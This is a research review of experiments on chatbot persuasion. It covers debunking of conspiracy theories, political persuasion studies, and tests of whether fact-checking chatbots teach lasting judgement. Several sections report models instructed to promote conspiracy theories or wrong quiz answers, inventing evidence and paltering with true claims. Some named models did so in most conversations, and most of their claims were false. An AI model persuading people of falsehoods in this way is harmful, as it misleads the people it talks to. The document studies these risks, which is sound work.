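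If people had learned this lesson in general, they should have applied it to the next shocking event, but the evidence that they did is weak. Two months after the Trump shooting, police caught a second suspected assassin. People who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about him. But the researchers had not registered the plan for the original Trump experiment in advance. After the Kirk experiment, they followed a registered plan and asked participants about a new attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in a conspiracy was only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, which could easily be chance. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the plausible range for that difference almost reached zero.

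*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations in which an AI checked their particular claims reduced their confidence more than telling them that they were wrong. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked about as well as tailoring it to the information they cited. The AI checked the claims in both versions, so this doesn't show that appeals to values could replace facts.

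A chatbot can also weaken a belief by asking questions. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a "street epistemologist", a chatbot that encouraged conspiracy believers to reflect on their uncertainties. The believers became less convinced, but so did people who reflected without talking to a chatbot. So such beliefs can shift without evidence from an AI, and some people may already have doubts that they haven't stopped to consider.

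### How much does volume matter?

The best evidence on volume comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values. Giving the models personal information about participants, such as their age, politics or initial opinion, added less than half a point on average. But even without that information,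 the models could respond to whatever participants wrote.

Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But this comparison covers only eight strategies, too few to establish a simple rule that more facts persuade more people. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05, which is almost no relationship, to 0.99.

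The number of claims doesn't fully explain other results. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain less than a sixth of the improvement.

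The short replies in *Just the Facts* are even harder to explain by volume. In that version, the AI wrote 588 words instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26. By the political rule, removing eight or nine claims should have made the conversation about 2.6 points less effective. Instead, the short version was 2.7 points more effective than the standard one, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more. This comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief. Still, it suggests that a persuader gains little by adding claims once it has answered a person's main reasons.

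Volume may matter more when AI is compared with people. In the 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covered 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. But coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

This is compatible with the success of short replies, because they were short only by a chatbot's standards. A person typing 40 words a minute would need about 15 minutes to type 588 words, even without stopping to think or look anything up. The standard conversations in 2024 took a little over eight minutes, including participants' reading and replying. Human debunkers may give too little evidence to answer someone properly, while chatbots often give much more than is needed.

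### Real evidence and convincing evidence

These experiments suggest that conspiracy believers can reason about their theories. People changed their minds much less when a chatbot withheld its reasons, and hardly at all when they read a list of facts that might not address their concerns. They responded most to specific answers to the points they had raised. Noticing whether an answer is relevant is part of reasoning, and people who simply believed whatever the AI concluded would not have shown this pattern.

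But people can notice that an answer is relevant without knowing whether it is true. Suppose one chatbot correctly tells the Moon-hoax believer that a rod held out the flag, and another invents the claim that NASA stiffened the fabric with starch. Both answers explain why the flag stood out without wind, and a listener could follow either one to the correct conclusion that the flag is no evidence of a hoax. Only someone who knew about the flag, or checked, could tell which answer was true.

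In the 2024 experiments, nearly all the claims that the fact-checker examined were true. Participants were therefore mostly responding to real evidence, but that accuracy came from the model. Researchers can only learn whether people would reject bad evidence by giving them some. Costello and colleagues did this when they let models lie in favour of conspiracy theories, and belief in those theories rose.

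A small group in the 2024 experiments offers only weak evidence that people can resist a bad argument. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and arguing with the AI did not significantly reduce their belief. But the plausible range for the effect ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, and the model may have confirmed that the conspiracy was real.

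The political experiments are more worrying because Hackenburg and colleagues' models became more persuasive even as their claims became less accurate. Listeners evidently did not notice enough of the errors to cancel out the gain. The less accurate models also supplied more information, so the results don't show that people found false claims more convincing than true ones.

How long a change lasts doesn't settle the matter either. Costello and colleagues took the two-month effect as a sign that participants had seriously considered the arguments, because psychologists have found that careful thought tends to produce lasting change. In the political experiments, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, even though information was also what persuaded people there. The difference may have more to do with the topics than with how carefully people thought. Someone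 who changes their mind about a tax will soon hear the other side again, but few people regularly hear someone argue well that the Moon landings were faked.

The best explanation of these results is that people judge whether a chatbot's evidence addresses their reasons, and take its accuracy largely on trust. Costello and colleagues recommend experiments that separately vary the amount, selection, specificity and sourcing of the evidence to learn more about which of these matter.

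Long replies make it harder for people to check the claims for themselves. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking the 26 claims in a standard debunking conversation would take 52 minutes, about six times as long as the conversation. Checking the short version would take 35 minutes. An operator who wanted people to check could ask the model for a handful of its strongest claims, with sources. Since the short replies worked at least as well as the long ones, this might reduce persuasion only slightly.

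## Does AI persuade better when it argues for the truth?

If people take a chatbot's claims largely on trust, an AI arguing for a falsehood might persuade them as well as one arguing for the truth. But true claims usually have better evidence behind them, which could make them more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

### The same theory, argued both ways

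The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant had rated between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. In every experiment except the third, they allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1. One participant rated the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49. After the AI described classified documents and laboratory tests, the participant raised the rating to 99.

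The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. It promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the other version, raising belief by about 12 points when it argued for them and lowering belief by about 13 when it argued against them. Neither experiment found a clear difference between the sizes of the two effects, and together the results are consistent with an average advantage for the truth of at most a few points.

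None of the four experiments included a control group that talked about something unrelated. The total gap between the two groups is still reliable, but splitting it into a rise and a fall assumes that people's ratings would otherwise have stayed the same. If ratings would have drifted down by a point or two anyway, as they did in some earlier control groups, these figures slightly understate how well the AI promoted the theories.

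Very large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a theory, which the averages don't show. It persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to largely give one up. This may be partly because a single fact can refute a theory, whereas even a good case for a secret plot usually leaves room for doubt.

In the first two experiments, people who had heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who had heard the case against it. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. They may have liked hearing support for something they half believed. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, presented this result as a main finding, but the latest version also reports an analysis of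 all four experiments that points in the opposite direction. It is therefore unclear whether people generally trust an AI more after it misleads them.

In the first experiment, the corrective conversation afterwards lowered misled participants' belief by about 18 points. In the fourth, everyone had this second conversation, and people whose first AI had argued against the theory remained sceptical. An honest AI that has read the whole conversation can evidently correct false beliefs without reversing accurate ones. But participants had the AI's help, so the result doesn't show that they would have found the errors themselves.

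### What equal effects say about the listener

The equal effects suggest that whatever resistance participants had to false arguments was too weak to cancel out the AI's advantage from being free to lie. They don't prove that participants ignored the quality of the evidence, because participants may have discounted weak arguments to some extent while the AI made up for it by inventing better ones.

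In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Belief in the theory rose by only 4.6 points when the AI argued for it, but still fell by 11.0 points when the AI argued against it.

Some of this change happened because the AI sometimes didn't follow its instructions. It didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model was in the second experiment. These figures imply that a little over half of the drop from 12 points to 4.6 came from weaker arguments, and the rest from conversations in which the AI didn't promote the theory. The calculation is rough,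 partly because the third experiment's participants were about ten years younger on average.

The researchers also compared arguing for the theory with arguing against it, using only conversations in which the AI would have followed either instruction. Arguing against it was 3.1 points more effective, with a plausible range from almost zero to 6.1. This suggests that the truth has a modest advantage when neither side is allowed to lie. An honest persuader has less evidence to offer when its conclusion is false, so the advantage doesn't depend on listeners spotting lies.

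### Misleading people with accurate claims

The instruction applied only to the AI's claims, so the AI could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An AI arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union and that NASA lost the original tapes of the first moonwalk, while leaving out the surviving copies of the broadcast and the rock samples.

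The AI often paltered, or misled people with true claims, even when it was free to lie. An automated fact-checker with access to the web rated only 26.5% of the first model's claims in favour of conspiracy theories as false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. This was almost as much as in the other pro-conspiracy conversations.

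In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by only 5.1 points. The instruction to be truthful therefore seems to have done more than remove false claims. The AI may also have added context or expressed more doubt, which would make paltering less effective but not prevent it.

### One model that mostly refused

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

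| Model | Average change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to convince people of the theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. People who talked to it became more sceptical. The other three models also lowered belief when told to, by 17 to 25 points, so they were highly persuasive in both directions.

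In this experiment, the only large advantage for truth came from what GPT-5.2 was willing to argue. Being convinced by GPT-5.2 is therefore better evidence that a claim is true than being convinced by Grok 4, even though the people who talked to GPT-5.2 didn't need to be any more discerning.

Among the models that promoted the theories, the one with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. This suggests that an AI can achieve most of its persuasive effect with accurate claims, and that it can still persuade people when it makes false claims very often. It doesn't prove that accuracy helped, because the models also differed in style and in the arguments they chose.

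### Believing a theory and posting about it

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

Hearing the case for the theory had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but each of these increases could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points. When the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it.

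Private beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so people seem to apply a stricter standard to what they say in public. This could slow the spread of a falsehood from a misled person to others. But people may hold back because conspiracy theories are embarrassing rather than because they are false. In that case, the same caution would also slow the spread of true claims that sound disreputable. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

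### Are conspiracy theories typical falsehoods?

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect substitute for false claims in general, and not all of them are clearly false. The participants' topics included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute, so an AI that argues for it isn't necessarily arguing against the truth.

Several features of these theories may also make falsehood look more persuasive than it usually is. Believers have spent decades collecting arguments about the Kennedy assassination and the Moon landings, and a language model has probably learned many of them. Few people have written at length to defend ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong boiling point for water. A theory about a cover-up can explain why the evidence for it is missing. Participants also chose theories they were unsure about, so the experiments left out any falsehood they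 would have recognised at once.

Quiz questions avoid some of these problems because they have definite answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

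| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong ones. It was more persuasive than the paid humans in both cases, and its lead was larger when it was misleading people. In a second study, the corresponding changes for DeepSeek v3 were a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5.

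Claude was almost twice as persuasive when it argued for the truth, measured by the share of available answers it changed. People working alone get about 30 of 100 answers wrong and 70 right. Claude corrected about 12 of the 30 wrong answers (41%) when it argued for the truth, and spoiled about 15 of the 70 right ones (22%) when it argued for falsehoods. The earlier figures seem to favour falsehood, but they don't adjust for the larger number of right answers a deceptive persuader can spoil.

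However, some people who gave the right answer were only guessing. Suppose all 30 wrong answers were guesses. With two options, about 30 of the right answers would also be guesses, which leaves 40 from people who knew the answer. If Claude couldn't change those 40, it corrected 12 of the 30 wrong guesses and changed 15 of the 30 right guesses to wrong answers. The truth would then have had no advantage among people who were guessing, and the whole difference would come from people who knew the answer. This is only an illustration, since some wrong answers may not have been guesses (an illusion can make people confidently wrong), but it shows why researchers need to measure what people knew beforehand.

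People also showed some sign of learning to resist Claude. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow it when it argued for the wrong answer, with no clear decline when it argued for the right one. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, people followed Claude less often on later questions. Neither pattern appeared with human persuaders.

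### When listeners resist falsehoods

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions mostly from physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered and rated their confidence from 0% to 100% before discussing some of the questions with an adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

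Jones and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of truth from that of the AI's reputation. They pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, who could not have told from its record whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% of the time when it was false.

This truth advantage grew with people's initial confidence in their answer, from about 1 percentage point among those who were 50% confident to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It grew mainly because confident people were harder to talk out of correct answers. Among people who were initially right, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who were initially wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

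This fits well with the conspiracy experiments. A confidence of 0% here means no preference between two answers, like a rating of 50 on the conspiracy scale. A confidence of 50% is halfway to certainty, like a rating of 25 or 75. Everyone in those experiments started between 25 and 75, the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. Promoting the same theories might be much harder with people who already had good reasons to reject them.

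Confident people may do better because they know something that conflicts with the AI's case, and a conversation gives them a chance to notice it. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. They were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. In comparable conversations, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. That comparison is harder to interpret because each participant's adviser was either always right or always wrong, although participants weren't told which.

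The AI's limits as a persuader also contributed to the truth advantage. It conceded that the participant was right in 8.0% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Some false answers were very hard to defend, such as the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and reaches full size on day ten was half that size on day five (the correct answer is day nine). When the conversations in which the AI conceded were excluded, the average truth advantage was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the link with confidence remained.

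This kind of limit may disappear as models improve. GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer to the questions used in the last experiment. GPT-5, which replaced it for that experiment, did not give up in any of its 702 conversations. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can also make a model less willing to argue for falsehoods, at least for conspiracy theories. A wrong answer about billiard balls may not look harmful enough to trigger the same safeguards.

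In the last experiment, the gap in success between true and false answers was wider for human persuaders than for the AI. Humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI, though chance could explain the difference between the two gaps. People were particularly bad at arguing for an answer they had themselves rejected as false. The AI could argue fluently for either side, so its listeners lacked a clue that human liars often give.

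Models may also argue better for whatever answer they would have given anyway. The true answer was nearly always the one the AI would have given to a neutral question, so the experiments can't separate these two explanations. If so, the advantage would disappear, or even favour falsehood, on subjects where a model is mistaken. The human results are more encouraging, because people who argued for a true answer did about as well whether or not they had first answered the question correctly. The truth can therefore help even someone who didn't initially believe it.

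### Elections

Researchers can check the accuracy of each side's claims in an election, even though no side is the true one. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. They told the models to stay factual, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

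The AI was less persuasive when it argued for the less accurate side in the United States, but more persuasive when it did so in Canada. In the United States, conversations raised the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by 2.1 percentage points when the AI supported her, and the share for Donald Trump by 1.4 points when it supported him. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the increase for Poilievre was only 2.5 points, so evidence helped persuade people even on the side where more of it was wrong.

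This doesn't mean that inaccurate claims persuade people better, as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out. The candidates differed in many ways besides the accuracy of the claims about them, and a voter can have good reasons for choosing a candidate even if the AI arguing for that candidate makes mistakes.

The results do show a weakness in relying on an instruction to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the models have more information about some political positions than others, so their errors are uneven even when they follow the same instruction. If two campaigns each told the same AI to use only facts, one candidate's audience would still hear more false claims than the other's.

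## Do people judge new claims better afterwards, without the AI?

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident of a correct answer were harder to mislead, probably because they knew something relevant. A conversation that corrects one belief could therefore protect people later if it also taught them something they could use on other claims. To test this, researchers have to have people judge new claims without the AI.

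Early studies tested only whether AI helped people while they were reading its verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people an LLM's fact-checks of political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human-written fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

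Later systems can search the web, and they help people much more during use. In two of the experiments below, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. Whether people keep any of that improvement after they close the chat is a harder question.

### A month of talking about the news

Rani and colleagues recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. At the start of each session, participants judged four news items alone. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes. Participants then discussed the items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

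The chatbot combined GPT-4o with Google search. It worked much like the one in the conspiracy experiments, but argued for the correct answer for up to nine rounds. The researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong in testing. Participants switched in 81% of the conversations they started with the wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99% of those they started with the right one.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 points while people had the chatbot's help. But on the new items they judged alone at the end of each session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this loss was on fake items, and people recognised real news about as well as before.

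The 15-point drop at the end of the sessions may not mean that the chatbot did lasting damage to people's judgement, because such damage should also have shown up clearly at the start of the later sessions. Participants judged items alone then too, two weeks after their last conversation. Their accuracy was slightly higher in week 2 than at the start of week 0, and in week 4 it was only 6.8 points lower, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

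Tiredness may explain part of the difference, because the final test came at the end of a 40-minute session. But people were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, so tiredness can explain the decline only if they became more tired, or less willing to make an effort, as the study went on. That is plausible for people doing the same paid task for the third time. They may also have got used to being given the answer and stopped looking hard at the pictures. That would be a real effect of the chatbot, though it apparently mostly wore off between sessions.

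The size of the drop is uncertain. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Each final test had only four new items, so one extra mistake lowered a person's score by 25 percentage points. The study used 49 items in total, and if those in the last session happened to be harder, that alone would have lowered accuracy.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that took the same tests but never used the chatbot. This is the most serious limitation, because nobody knows how much accuracy would have changed anyway. The study is reasonable evidence that a dozen conversations with an accurate, persuasive chatbot gave people no lasting skill at spotting fake news, but much weaker evidence that the conversations did lasting harm.

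Participants judged their own learning poorly. About a quarter started out sceptical and came to believe the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, although accuracy without it did not improve overall. Others noticed that the chatbot was doing the work. One described being "fairly passive in this process" while it checked the stories.

### People who had no AI

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, provide the comparison group that the month-long study lacked. Althea is a fact-checking system that searches for evidence about a claim. The researchers randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups:

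- One group received Althea's verdict on each claim, with the supporting evidence.
- Another explored each claim with Althea. They chose whether to look into its source, existing fact-checks, the evidence or the arguments on both sides, and gave provisional judgements as they went.
- A control group read unrelated news.

The researchers later recruited another 321 people to check the claims by themselves, using any websites or tools they liked. About ten days after the first session, participants judged claims without Althea. Five of these claims were new to everyone.

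| Group | Correct after the first session | Correct on the same claims ten days later | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Althea's verdicts | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploring with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

Right after the session, people who had used Althea were about 25 points more accurate than the control group. Ten days later, they were still 8 or 9 points ahead on the same claims. They had no advantage on new claims.

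They had no clear disadvantage either. The reported test results imply that exploring with Althea could have lowered accuracy on new claims by up to about 10 points or raised it by up to about 5, and the range for verdicts is similar. This is consistent with modest harm or modest learning, but not with a lasting loss of 15 points. Participants had only one session with Althea, so the result doesn't show what months of use would do.

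*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by some of the same researchers in the United States, India and Singapore. The analysis covered about 2,200 people, who judged genuine photographs, some with false captions. One showed Singapore's president with the president of Ukraine, with a caption about a visit from New Zealand's prime minister. Participants received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot, or unrelated news.

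The chatbot asked people whether the photograph matched its caption, whether the caption matched the evidence, where the claim came from and what else was known about it, and gave its verdict only at the end. Someone who learned these steps could use them on other photographs, so this tests transfer better than a conversation about one conspiracy theory does.

Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot judged the claims better than the control group did, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People in all three groups that received a correction became less willing to share false claims, and links alone had about as much effect on sharing as the conversation. A week later, none of the three groups judged claims reliably better than the control group.

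Jaidka and colleagues argue that the chatbot group lost more than it had gained, and that in India the conversations may even have harmed people's judgement of new claims. The combined results from the three countries don't clearly support this. On a five-point scale, the chatbot group started about 0.07 points ahead of the control group, then lost about 0.10 points relative to it over the next week, a change that could be due to chance. These figures come from slightly different analyses, but together they put the two groups roughly level.

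The decline in India was larger by one measure, and it also appeared on claims that people had not discussed with the chatbot. But each Indian participant judged only two or three items in the first session, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the three countries. Harm in India is possible, but another trial would have to confirm it.

The transcripts suggest one reason people learned so little. Few participants replied to the chatbot's final summary, but most of those who did simply accepted its conclusion. One wrote, "I will accept this as fact".

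The evidence of harm is stronger for other kinds of task. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. These results make it more plausible that the chatbot caused some of the drop at the end of Rani and colleagues' sessions. But solving a maths problem usually takes more persistence than judging a headline, so the effect may be smaller for news.

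### Open-mindedness after a debunking conversation

People who have just given up a conspiracy theory might learn more than people who have checked a few headlines, because they discovered they were wrong about something they took seriously. The evidence for this is indirect. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, 623 participants completed the questionnaire about open-minded thinking, and Costello and colleagues compared their scores.

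The average scores of people who had argued with the AI about their theory and people who had discussed something else differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. With a gap that small, the average member of the higher-scoring group would score above about 52% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A gap of 0.20, at the edge of the plausible range, would raise that figure only to 58%.

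The conversations had greatly reduced belief in the chosen theory, so a successful debunking evidently doesn't make people see themselves as much more open to evidence. But the questionnaire measures people's attitudes to evidence, not how well they use it. The person who believed the Moon landings were faked could learn to ask how a photographer had set the camera and still give the same answers about whether evidence matters more than belief. They could also describe themselves as more open-minded without judging claims any better.

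### Can a chatbot teach by asking questions?

A chatbot that finds the evidence, explains it and states the conclusion gives people little practice at doing these things themselves. It could instead ask them what looks odd about a picture or where they would check a claim.

Rani and colleagues used an LLM to label the strategies in each conversation, then compared these with people's accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy while people had the chatbot's help (−0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (+0.29). Psychologists studying learning have found a similar pattern, in which practice that feels harder and produces more mistakes at the time helps people remember more later.

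However, guiding questions correlated even more strongly (+0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that questions in earlier sessions had taught people something. But people who were already good at spotting fakes may have said more about the pictures, which gave the chatbot more to ask about. They would then have kept doing well whatever it asked.

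The correlations are also weak evidence. The one with later accuracy barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers began with 21 strategies, enough for about one to reach that level by chance. Not every kind of question went with better judgement, since people tended to do worse on new items when the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42).

An experiment can control who is asked what. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether statements about divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received an explanation from an AI, and others received the same information as a question. In the Moon-landing case, the AI might ask whether a photograph without stars must be a fake, instead of explaining why it need not be. People given questions recognised flawed reasoning better than those given explanations, even though the explanations were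 always correct. This shows that questions can prompt people to reason, but they could see the questions while they answered, so the experiment didn't test whether they reason better once the questions stop.

In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that only asked conspiracy believers about their reasons and doubts. It did not weaken belief significantly more than having them list either reasons or doubts in a text box.

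Asking people for their doubts seems to weaken ordinary beliefs as well as bad ones. People who wrote down their doubts about ordinary ideas, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, lowered their ratings of those ideas about as much as others did for bad beliefs. The method may therefore be close to what Scott Alexander calls symmetric, meaning that it works equally well against true and false beliefs. Meyer and colleagues warn that someone could use it to weaken true ones.

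Some of the fall may also have happened without reflection. Meyer and colleagues chose beliefs that people had rated fairly highly and had no group that skipped the exercise, so they couldn't measure how far ratings would have fallen anyway. This could help explain why even listing reasons in favour of a theory weakened belief in it, though people may also have found that they had fewer reasons than they thought. The study did not test people on new claims.

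The three-country trial tested this with a chatbot that asked questions at every step, and found no lasting benefit. However, the chatbot followed a fixed script, and participants complained about slow replies and repetition, so a more flexible tutor might do better.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, describe a design for a tutor. Suppose someone argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in a scandal. The tutor separates the claim, the evidence and the unstated assumption that connects them, which here is that a friend's behaviour reflects on the candidate. It asks for evidence if the person has given none, and asks about the assumption if that is missing. It challenges the logic only when the argument is complete.

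Ordinary models don't reliably teach this way. In 53% of the lessons that Shi and colleagues simulated with GPT-4o, the model never explicitly challenged the student's argument. Twenty people who tried the new tutor preferred it to ordinary models, but their ratings don't measure whether they became better at recognising fallacies.

The clearest evidence that design matters comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints than without AI. In a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than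 those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints did about as well.

The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but much better practice scores still didn't lead to better exam results. Skills should transfer relatively easily in mathematics, because students practise a method and then take an exam that requires it. A person who discusses a rumour with a chatbot may not meet a similar one for months.

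### Quick correction and slow learning

In the *Althea* experiment, people who had searched alone did best on new claims. They scored 77.1%, about 16 points above the control group. Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves accuracy at the time is least likely to teach people to check claims for themselves.

This depends on a comparison that was not randomised, because the researchers recruited the people who searched alone separately. Only 45.8% of them returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been more able or more diligent. Those who dropped out would have had to average about 48% on the new claims, a low but possible score, to bring the whole group down to the control group's 61%. Some people who searched the web in the first session may also have done so at the follow-up, when they were supposed to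 judge the claims unaided.

The randomised groups alone show no trade-off between correcting beliefs immediately and judging new claims later. Both kinds of help from Althea produced a large immediate gain, but neither made a measurable difference on new claims. Exploring a claim step by step was supposed to teach people more than a finished verdict, but it corrected beliefs just as well and taught no more. Althea still gathered and organised the evidence during this exploration, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an AI left more of that work to the user.

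If the advantage of searching alone is real, someone who relied on Althea would be right about 84% of the time with it and 61% without it, while someone who had practised alone would be right about 77% of the time. The person relying on Althea would then be right more often overall if they could use it for more than about 70% of claims. Someone who had practised alone could also use Althea, and might then get the benefit of both.

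Another approach is to teach people what to look for without correcting any particular belief. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of their 749 American participants about common persuasion strategies in misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. These participants practised on three claims with feedback. The fullest version of the lesson also included a reminder that a claim can use such a strategy and still be true. Everyone then rated 20 new claims, some true and some false.

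The full lesson did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. It did seem to help with unfamiliar claims, where the gap grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so people had not simply become more suspicious of all claims. But Guo and colleagues measured this straight after the lesson, and the benefit may fade as it did in the other studies.

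People also struggle to teach this skill, so it would be unfair to blame chatbots alone for failing to teach it. Jaidka and colleagues cite a trial in India in which an hour of in-person media-literacy training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Practice with feedback has produced more promising results, such as those of Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues with labelled headlines. Rani and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer before the chatbot responded, but they discussed only four items per session, which may be too few to learn from.

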